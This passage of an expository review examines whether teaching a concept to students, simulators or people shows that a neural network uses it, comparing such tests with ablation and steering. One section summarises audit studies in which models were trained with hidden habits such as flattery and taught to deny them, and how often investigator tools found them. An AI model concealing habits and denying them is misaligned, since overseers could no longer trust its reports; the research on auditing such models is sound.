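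Whichever key researchers use, people's success with a concept does not show that the network uses it. The pathologists in Monza would have obtained the same hazard ratios if the survival network had been deleted before they began scoring slides. Training on survival data favours features that predict survival, so the result makes it somewhat more plausible that the network uses this one. But training also favours anything that usually accompanies the feature, and the pathologists' scores cannot show which of these the network uses.

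Delavari and colleagues treat the network's visualisations as a source of hypotheses, not a precise account of how it decides. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a later study of diabetic eye disease, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) add that saliency maps show which regions matter to a network but not which features within them. The five confirmed differences are therefore facts about retinas that the network may or may not use. One could find out more by digitally lightening only the area around the optic disc in men's photographs and checking whether the network becomes less likely to classify them as male.

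## How the result depends on the choice of learner

In the retinal study, ophthalmologists and complete beginners gained about equally from the same lesson, but neither group had known the features beforehand. When learners differ in what they already know, the same lesson can produce very different gains, so whether a concept is teachable depends on the learner.

### Learners that know too little or too much

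The table gives invented results for two lessons on the same chess concept. One lesson explains a long plan in detail, and the other gives a rule of thumb. Gains are in percentage points above the score after control lessons.

| Learner | Score after control lessons | Gain from detailed lesson | Gain from simple lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 8% | 1 | 6 |
| Club player | 27% | 18 | 9 |
| Master | 50% | 12 | 2 |
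| Almost the teacher's equal | 92% | 1 | 0 |

The beginner cannot follow the detailed lesson, while the strongest player already knows the plan or can work it out during the test. A researcher who tested only one of these two would conclude that the detailed lesson taught almost nothing. The beginner's results also rank the simple lesson first, while the club player's rank it second. The comparison between the club player and the master depends on the measure, because the club player gained more points but both removed about a quarter of their remaining errors.

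Weak language models show the same difficulty. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained students on other models' step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). Students with up to 3 billion weights did not consistently benefit from long chains or from larger teachers. They did better with shorter, simpler reasoning, and better still with a mixture of long and short chains. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch between teacher and student a capacity gap. It accepts that the gap exists but questions whether the usual experiments show how much it matters in practice.

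Researchers can estimate before training whether a lesson suits a student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) looks for reasoning that is informative for the student but still close to what the student might write itself. It measures how informative a word is by its surprisal, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student assigns to that word, and how close the word is by its rank among the student's possible next words. A word with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6, so it is quite informative, but it may still be the student's third most likely word.

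### Continuing another model's reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave the reasoning of 12 stronger models to the same two weak learners, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They used only open models as the stronger ones, because commercial models show only summaries of their reasoning. The stronger models solved problems from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and law-school logic tests. The researchers cut off the written reasoning, or trace, for each correct answer after three sentences, six sentences and so on. The learners continued from each cut and gave an answer.

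Let *f*(*W*, *p*, *x*) be 1 if the weak model *W* answers correctly after reading the first *x* percent of trace *p*, and 0 if it does not. Averaging over the traces, and then over the weak models, gives μ(*x*). The first-order transfer utility of a strong model is the average of this curve:

transfer utility = (1/|*X*|) Σ μ(*x*), for *x* in *X* = {2, 4, …, 100}

If traces were cut at only four points, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, a model whose traces led to correct answers in 30%, 40%, 60% and 90% of cases at those points would score the average, 55%. A trace that began with the answer would score close to 100% without teaching any method. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also calculate a second-order score, which is low when the weak models' first correct answers all come at about the same point.

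The ranking of the 12 strong models depended little on which weak model continued the traces. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.90 between the rankings from Phi and Llama. With stronger learners, including one with 70 billion weights, the correlation with Phi's ranking was still 0.74 to 0.93. But when one of these learners, Qwen2.5-14B, continued the traces, the four strong models built on Qwen models moved up by an average of two places in mathematics.

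Roytburg and colleagues checked whether the ranking reflected the length of the traces rather than the quality of the reasoning. Longer traces tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. After they adjusted for length, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the original across the three tests combined. In the separate tests, the correlation was 0.80 for logic but only 0.41 for mathematics and 0.44 for science, so length may explain much of the ranking in those two.

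The other check dropped every cut at which the trace had already stated the correct answer. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals, but Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science, so its high scores depended partly on stating answers early. Some leakage may remain, because the detector for mathematics caught only 74% of the stated answers in a hand-labelled sample.

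### Explaining well and performing well

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 in transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B ranked eighth in accuracy and second in transfer utility. Across the 36 combinations of model and test, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, or −0.37 after adjustment for length. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training methods produce reasoning that works for strong models but is hard for weaker ones to use.

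The evidence for a negative relationship is weaker than it looks, because much of the correlation comes from combining the three tests. The strong models were most accurate in mathematics (83% on average) and least accurate in science (50%). Transfer utility was lowest in mathematics (45%) and highest in science (55%), perhaps partly because the science questions were multiple choice. Within each test, the published scores give correlations of only about −0.25 for mathematics, −0.13 for science and −0.06 for logic. With 12 models, all three are compatible with no relationship.

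The choice of problems could also have created a negative correlation. Roytburg and colleagues write that they used only problems that all 12 models had solved, but their formula and appendix refer to each model's own correct traces. If they used each model's own correct traces, those from less accurate models were for easier problems on average, which the weak models would also find easier. A cautious reading is that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its reasoning will help a weaker model.

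A trace can also be useful without being a true account of how the strong model reached its answer. The score depends only on whether the weak model solves the problem, so a worked textbook solution could score very well. An accurate record could score badly if it left out steps that the strong model did not need to write down.

Scores were 33 points lower on average with traces that ended in a wrong answer than with correct traces. But the models with the most useful correct traces also tended to have the most useful wrong ones, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81. Reasoning can evidently contain helpful work even when it leads to a wrong answer.

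Helping a learner solve a problem also differs from helping it check a solution. In another experiment, a language model inserted errors into correct mathematical traces, and weak models judged whether each trace was right. Phi and a third weak model, OLMo-3-7B, tended to do better with traces from models that had high transfer utility (correlations of 0.85 and 0.84), while Llama tended to do worse with them (−0.61). Llama's balanced accuracy was only 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was probably too weak for its results to be good evidence about the traces.

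### Judges and trained students

Changing the weak model had little effect on the ranking of traces, but changing how the learner uses an explanation can make a large difference. In the two-student test described earlier, Hong and Roth measured what a student gains from training on a model's explanations. They also gave the same explanations to a judge, GPT-5-mini, which predicted the model's answer to another question on the same passage. The table shows the student's and the judge's gains in exact matches, in percentage points, for two of the models.

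| Explanation | Llama: judge | Llama: student | Mistral: judge | Mistral: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| Written after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Template naming the most influential sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Template naming the most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

Chain of thought helped in both tests. The results differed for the sentence templates, which quote the sentence with the highest attribution score and state that the model relied on it. These templates ranked second with the judge but did not help the students. For Mistral, the top-ranked kind of explanation also differed between the two tests.

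The likely reason is that the judge lacked information that the students had. The prompts that Hong and Roth print give the judge both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. A quoted sentence would then give the judge part of the missing text, whereas the students could read the whole passage during their test. For Llama, even quoting a random sentence raised the judge's accuracy by 4.5 points. The sentence chosen by the attribution method raised it by 16.9 points, so the method did add something, but some of that gain may have come from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

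A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, gained only 3.9 points from the sentence template for Llama, compared with 17.9 from chain of thought, so one judge's result is a weak basis for recommending templates. Hong and Roth also report rank correlations between the judge's gains and the students', which were highest for chain of thought and weak or negative for templates. The gains themselves are more informative, because each correlation covers three models and two closely related scores, or at most six data points.

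### Machines in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate their results with machines. In 2022, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* proposed training a network on the information participants would see and using its accuracy to choose which explanations to test on people. In one task, the network and the participants had to predict whether a model's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. With explanations from LIME, the network's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 99.7%, and people's from 48.6% to 69.4%.

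The network was less useful for comparing weaker explanations. Two other methods raised its accuracy slightly, to about 64%, but people using them scored 41.4% and 45.7%, somewhat below the group without explanations. With 20 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, small differences between networks may not carry over to people.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ask language models that can also process images to answer as if they were participants, without training them first. They adapted five human studies and compared the results of 14 models with those of the original participants. In the study closest to a teachability test, by Warren and colleagues, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol content. One group saw how each example would have to change for its answer to flip and scored 63.6%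 on new cases. A second group was shown which feature had contributed to each answer and scored 61.4%. A control group scored 59.0%.

The models probably knew the real formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues invented a rule with five unnamed features. Each model saw five examples and answered 300 questions under each of the three conditions. For 13 of the 14 models, the ranking of the conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, and for eight the two rankings were identical.

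A correlation based on only three conditions is weak evidence. Three items have six possible orders. One matches the human order exactly, and two more give a correlation of 0.5, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would have a positive correlation half the time. Thirteen positive results out of 14 would still be very unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but they were all given the same five examples. If those examples happened to suit one kind of explanation, many models would benefit at once. The table gives the number of conditions behind each correlation in four of the studies.

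| Task | Conditions | Models with a positive correlation | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule | 3 | 13 of 14 | 0.71 |
| Using advice from an AI system | 3 | 14 of 14 | 0.67 |
| Deciding whether to see a film | 6 | 14 of 14 | 0.76 |
| Improving a classifier's training data | 3 | 12 of 14 | 0.57 |

The fifth study measured whether models were less willing to follow more demanding advice on getting a loan. It did not match the models' ratings to individual human ratings.

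In the teaching comparison, the condition that showed how answers would flip also gave the models five extra labelled cases, so they may have learned from those cases and not from the explanation. The models could also consult the lesson while answering, whereas people had a training phase and then a test. The experiment therefore cannot predict how much people remember.

Kenny and colleagues do not expect the models to match people's scores, only their rankings. They write a model's average score under condition *i* as the human average *h*(*i*) plus an error *e*(*i*). The model is certain to rank two conditions as people do if

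|*e*(*i*) − *e*(*j*)| < |*h*(*i*) − *h*(*j*)|

Suppose a model scored 85% where people scored 63.6%, and 82% where they scored 59.0%. Its errors are large, at 21.4 and 23.0 points, but they differ by only 1.6 points. That is less than the 4.6-point difference between the human scores, so the model's scores fall in the same order. The human scores for the two explanation groups differ by only 2.2 points, so a much smaller difference between the model's errors could reverse their order. The human ranking is also uncertain when differences are this small, but the paper calculates its confidence intervals as if that ranking were fixed.

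Across 26 comparisons, the models tended to reproduce larger human differences more often (correlation of 0.54). They were less suitable when they could already do the task. In a second version of the advice study, which used short biographies, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their scores. Stronger models were also not always better stand-ins. GPT-5 mini had the highest average correlation across all five studies, 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the newer GPT-5.5.

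Machine participants therefore seem useful for deciding which explanations to test on people first, especially when the expected differences are large. They cannot replace testing on people. In the film-review study, crowdworkers did not measurably benefit from highlights that had helped networks.

### Results for several learners

Researchers can test a concept on learners that range from barely able to follow the lesson to almost as good as the teacher. At least one learner should be unrelated to the teacher, since a related learner may have an advantage. Testing strong learners also matters, because some explanations that help weak learners mislead strong ones.

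For each learner, the report should give the score before the lessons, after control lessons and after the real ones. Transfer utility, for example, is an average accuracy that leaves out how well the learner does without a trace. On 151 mathematics problems, Phi scored 49% to 75%, depending on whose traces it read. Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to reason, scored 83% to 98%, which makes every trace look more useful. But without any trace, Qwen3-4B's score on these problems was 64 percentage points higher than the average for Phi and Llama. If Phi and Llama solved about 21% of them alone, as they did in the whole collection, Qwen3-4B would have solved about 85% alone, and the least useful traces would have given it no help.

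Researchers should also report which concepts or explanations change rank from one learner to another, and by how much. An average correlation is not enough, since Kimi-K2 fell seven places in science even though the average was 0.84. A concept that helps only one learner may depend on knowledge the others lack, or on a quirk that learner shares with the teacher. Teaching the other learners the missing prerequisites and repeating the test would help distinguish these two possibilities.

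## Concepts that can be taught but are not used, and the three tests compared

Testing several learners shows who can learn a concept, but not whether the teacher uses it. The thought experiment about photographs sorted by brightness illustrated this with an invented network. Researchers have since found real networks that encode information their outputs barely depend on.

### Encoded but not used

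In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical properties from the final activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. One probe recognised the first word of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers erased this information from the activations, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they erased detailed parts of speech instead, it fell from 94.1% to 12.3%.

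Across the six properties tested, how easily a probe could read a property was almost unrelated to how much BERT depended on it (rank correlation 0.085). A probe is itself a simple learner taught with labelled examples, so a student network could probably learn to recognise phrase starts as easily as a probe does.

BERT could see the word it was predicting in these tests. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, so BERT may have made slight use of this information. The test also covers only the last step of the computation, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

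A model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what the model encodes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. He measured performance with d′, roughly the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, where 0 means guessing. On newspaper articles, probes reached a d′ of at least 1.65 in every model. After assistant training, however, Qwen3-8B's answers had a d′ of −1.01, which means it tended to lean more towards "AI" for texts written by people than for texts written by AI.

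Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the probes' success is less impressive than it looks. The probes may have detected facts about wording that almost any encoding of the text would preserve.

Laubrock's second task involved true and false statements, some containing the word "not". Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but this information did not affect several models' answers until they had the assistant training. A probe can therefore read the same property in two versions of a model even if the property affects the answers of only one. Lessons based on a probe could work equally well for both versions.

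### Features from untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a useful control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then judged whether marked words in other passages fitted the description.

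For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave a word a new random encoding each time it appeared. But features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words or word fragments, while features from the trained network became less tied to single words in later layers.

A feature that responds only to "bank" is easy to describe and teach, but it can arise in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already in text. The overlap was smaller for small models. They also cite earlier work in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. This problem may therefore affect chess concepts less.

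Some of these scores can also be reached without the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. Passages that activated a feature averaged 1.9 marked words or word fragments, while passages that did not averaged 3.6. A rule that only counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

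That rule needed the number of marks in the non-activating passages as an input. A second rule, which derived this number from the marks in each test, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The language models did not seem to be counting marks, and Chen did not find that published rankings were wrong. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher.

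The score should change when the descriptions change. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) report in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common measures fail this check, giving the same score even after massive changes to the concept labels.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. So an autoencoder can reproduce a network's activations fairly well even when most of its features are not the ones that generated them.

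### Ablation

Ablation is a causal test that removes the concept from the activations. Let *h* be an activation vector and *v* a concept vector of length 1. The researcher subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

If *h* = (3, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the concept score *h* · *v* is 2.6. Then *h*′ is (1.44, −1.08), and its concept score is 0. The researcher runs the rest of the network on *h*′ and compares the output with the original.

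Removing almost anything can harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. They removed the same number of random directions, which should do less damage if the concept matters. They also gave the network the erased labels as a separate input and retrained its last step. If performance recovered, losing the labels was enough to explain the damage.

These controls exposed a problem with the original BERT experiment. Its method removed directions until no linear classifier could read the property, which took 585 directions for detailed parts of speech. Even removing 585 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 56.5%. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with the old method and two newer ones.

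| Removal method | Directions removed | Accuracy without part of speech | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the repeat, the original method did less damage than random removal, so its result was not evidence that BERT used parts of speech. The newer methods provide that evidence, but they also suggest that BERT depends on them much less than a fall to 12.3% implied. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because they lacked the data.

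Ablation can also miss a concept that the network uses. The network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, or encode it in a way that removing a few directions does not erase. Later layers can compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. A specific, well-controlled change in the output is therefore stronger evidence that the network uses a concept than an unchanged output is that it doesn't.

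### Steering

Steering adds the concept instead of removing it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe a common recipe. To make an honesty vector, the researcher collects pairs of honest and dishonest responses, records the model's activations at the end of each, and takes the difference. While the model writes a new answer, the researcher adds this vector at the same layer:

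*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. If the vector represents honesty and the model uses it, the answers should become more honest. Random vectors of the same length again serve as the control.

Activation patching, a related test, replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that ablation tests the effect of losing information, while patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. A concept can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a network has two copies of a concept, adding to one copy may change the answer even though removing that copy has no effect. The amplification test that AlphaZero's researchers ran on familiar chess themes was a form of steering, so it would not have shown whether the network needed the vector.

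A strong push can put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the second number from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They also found that three common intervention methods produced activations unlike the natural ones in real networks.

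Such activations are often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But they can set off computations that the network never performs on ordinary inputs. The output then changes as predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them. In one task, the models chose between "he" and "she", and the researchers searched for the direction that best changed this choice. Excluding the pathways designed to be hardest to detect, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions depended mainly on planted pathways.

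Looking for unnatural activations at the point of intervention did not help identify interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway. On this task, their activations were, if anything, closer to natural ones. Liu and Chen had more success limiting later neurons to their normal ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. But this often failed when a pathway used an unusual combination of activations that were each within the normal range.

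Natural examples may be rare. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did so in one grammar task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. Testing a vector chosen in advance is probably safer than searching for whichever direction works.

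A causal score can also be too high for a whole set of features. Korznikov and colleagues tried to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, and those whose directions stayed random still scored 0.57 to 0.62. The method learns which of tens of thousands of features to edit, so it can find a combination that works even if no single feature represents "country".

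### Planting a concept to see which methods find it

The most direct way to check an interpretability method is to use it on a network whose concepts are known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes compiling a simple program into a network's weights, so that the network runs exactly that program. More often, researchers train a rule or behavior into an existing model.

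They then need to decide what counts as a correct explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right answer from those that influence the model's answer. Finding the first kind supports a pattern claim, and finding the second supports a use claim.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed its own random rule, which used one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. Another language model received ten of a copy's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then predicted that copy's further decisions. This is a simulatability test in which the researchers know which facts the model uses.

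Some copies learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some learned no explanation. The table shows simulation accuracy.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Correct explanation learned | False explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
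| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer, helped most. A simpler method based on the output's sensitivity to each word also helped. Autoencoder features and circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the computation, made no reliable difference.

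Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools' scores depended on in the car task. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most 2.3% for autoencoder features and for the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. A tool like this can correctly show that the model encodes a car's colour even when the model doesn't use colour to make the decision.

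The false explanations lowered accuracy by about two points, so they correctly failed the simulatability test. But the facts in the false rules were unrelated to those in the true ones. If a false rule had been based on price when the model used horsepower, it might well have helped the simulator, because powerful cars tend to be expensive.

Success also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 models hidden habits, such as flattery, and trained the models not to admit to these habits. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the habit in 35.5% of runs. When a helper model supplied many opening passages for the model under investigation to continue, the rate rose to 58.0%.

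Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with models that had learned their habit from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. With those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models that had learned from demonstrations, the rate barely changed, from 33.5% to 34.4%.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, compared seven ways to plant the same habit in a model, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that most versions showed the habit about equally often, but how well the tools could find it still varied greatly, and no training method was always the easiest to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, also conclude that the training method affects what researchers can infer from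 a planted behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues then trained students on conversations written by these models, using a different base model for the students to avoid subliminal learning. The students picked up the habits, but the tools were generally much worse at finding them in the students. A student can therefore learn to behave like its teacher without encoding the behaviour in a form the same tools can read. This is another reason not to treat a student's success as evidence about the teacher's activations.

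Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. The tools that gave no benefit in *Would this change your answer?* had all helped in earlier work with planted behaviours. They changed the predictions about natural behaviour, but the useful and misleading hints roughly cancelled out.

None of these benchmarks measures how often a lesson built from prototypes would succeed when the model doesn't use the concept being taught. The Pando models would be well suited to measuring this. Researchers could find one vector for a fact that the model's rule uses and another for a fact it doesn't, teach a student with examples selected using each vector, and repeat this across hundreds of models. Comparing the success rates for the two kinds of vector would show how well a successful lesson predicts that the model uses the concept.

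### Six cases

The next table gives the likely results of the three kinds of teaching test in six cases. In these cases, the student's control learns from random examples, the simulator sees an explanation of each test case, and people's answers are checked against an outside fact, such as patients' survival. A test passes if the learner gains more than its control.

| Case | Does the model use the concept? | Student network | Simulator | People |
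|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real concept the learner can grasp | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A real pattern the model ignores | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A concept beyond the learner | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| An explanation that leaks the answer | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A hidden signal in the lessons | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A concept the learner already knew | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail |

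The earlier example of an ignored pattern was a network that encodes contact between tumour and fat but scores risk by how abnormal the cells look. People who learn to look for contact with fat will predict survival better, because that contact is related to survival. The simulator will also improve if tumours that touch fat tend to have abnormal cells. The student can improve just because the chosen slides resemble one another.

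This network gives the same results as one that does use contact with fat, so no combination of these three tests can tell the two apart. A counterfactual simulatability test could, because if researchers edited a slide to separate the tumour from the fat without changing its cells, the network's score would stay the same and the explanation would mislead the simulator. A stricter control, with examples chosen by an arbitrary vector, might also make the student fail.

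When a concept is too hard for the learner, the learner's failure isn't evidence about whether the model uses that concept. The simulator has a small advantage here because it can consult the explanation during the test. People may be able to apply a complicated rule they can't remember if it is written down.

An explanation's wording can leak the answer, for example by mentioning fat whenever the score is high and cells whenever it is low. The simulator will then do well even if the network uses neither concept. The student and the people are tested without explanations, so these cues no longer help them. Testing the simulator without explanations of the test cases also removes these cues, but it doesn't prevent every leak, as Poché and colleagues showed by testing an empty explanation.

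The simulator's weights don't change during the test, so a hidden signal should have little effect on it, and people are unlikely to respond to the tiny differences in probability that can carry such a signal. If the student passes but the simulator and the people both fail, that is a reason to suspect a hidden signal, although the concept might also be too difficult to explain in words.

A learner that already knew the concept may get an excellent final score but has little left to gain. A researcher who reported only final scores would count this as a success. The table marks this case as a "fail", but a learner that had given a familiar concept too little weight can still improve.

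In all six cases, a perfect causal test would correctly show whether the concept is used, because it doesn't involve a learner. Real causal tests make mistakes, but many of their mistakes have different causes from those of teaching tests, so the two kinds of test are more informative together than either is alone.

### How much a second test adds

As an invented example, suppose researchers have 1,000 candidate concepts, of which the model uses 100. A teachability test passes 80% of the concepts the model uses and 20% of those it doesn't. An independent causal test passes 70% and 10%, respectively.

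| Candidates remaining | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After the teachability test | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| After the causal test as well | 56 | 18 | 76% |

Most of the candidates that pass the first test are false, even though it passes real ones four times as often, because there were nine times as many false candidates to begin with. The same calculation is shorter with odds, the number of real candidates divided by the number of false ones. As before, each test multiplies them by the ratio of its two pass rates:

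(100/900) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.1) = 3.1

Odds of 3.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3.1/4.1, or 76%.

Suppose the researchers replace the causal test with a second teaching test, perhaps with people instead of a student network. If its errors were independent of the first test's, and it again passed 80% of real candidates and 20% of false ones, 64 real and 36 false candidates would remain, so 64% would be real.

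But many of the 180 false candidates probably passed the first test because they are patterns that exist but that the model doesn't use, and people can learn those too. If 80% of the false candidates pass again, along with 90% of the real ones, 144 false and 72 real candidates remain. The share of real ones rises only from 31% to 33%. The second test adds little confirmation because it mostly repeats the first test's mistake.

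A causal test can also wrongly pass the same candidates as a teaching test. If the vector for contact with fat overlaps with the vector for abnormal cells, removing the first also removes part of the second, and the risk score will change even if the network does not use contact with fat. Suppose 30% of the remaining false candidates pass the causal test this way. The final group then contains 56 real and 54 false candidates, so the probability that a candidate in it is real is 51% instead of 76%. To keep the tests independent, researchers need to check that an ablation removes only the intended concept.

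Failing the causal test does not rule a concept out either. With the original rates, 24 real and 162 false candidates pass the lesson but fail the causal test. Each of these candidates has a 13% chance of being real, slightly higher than before either test.
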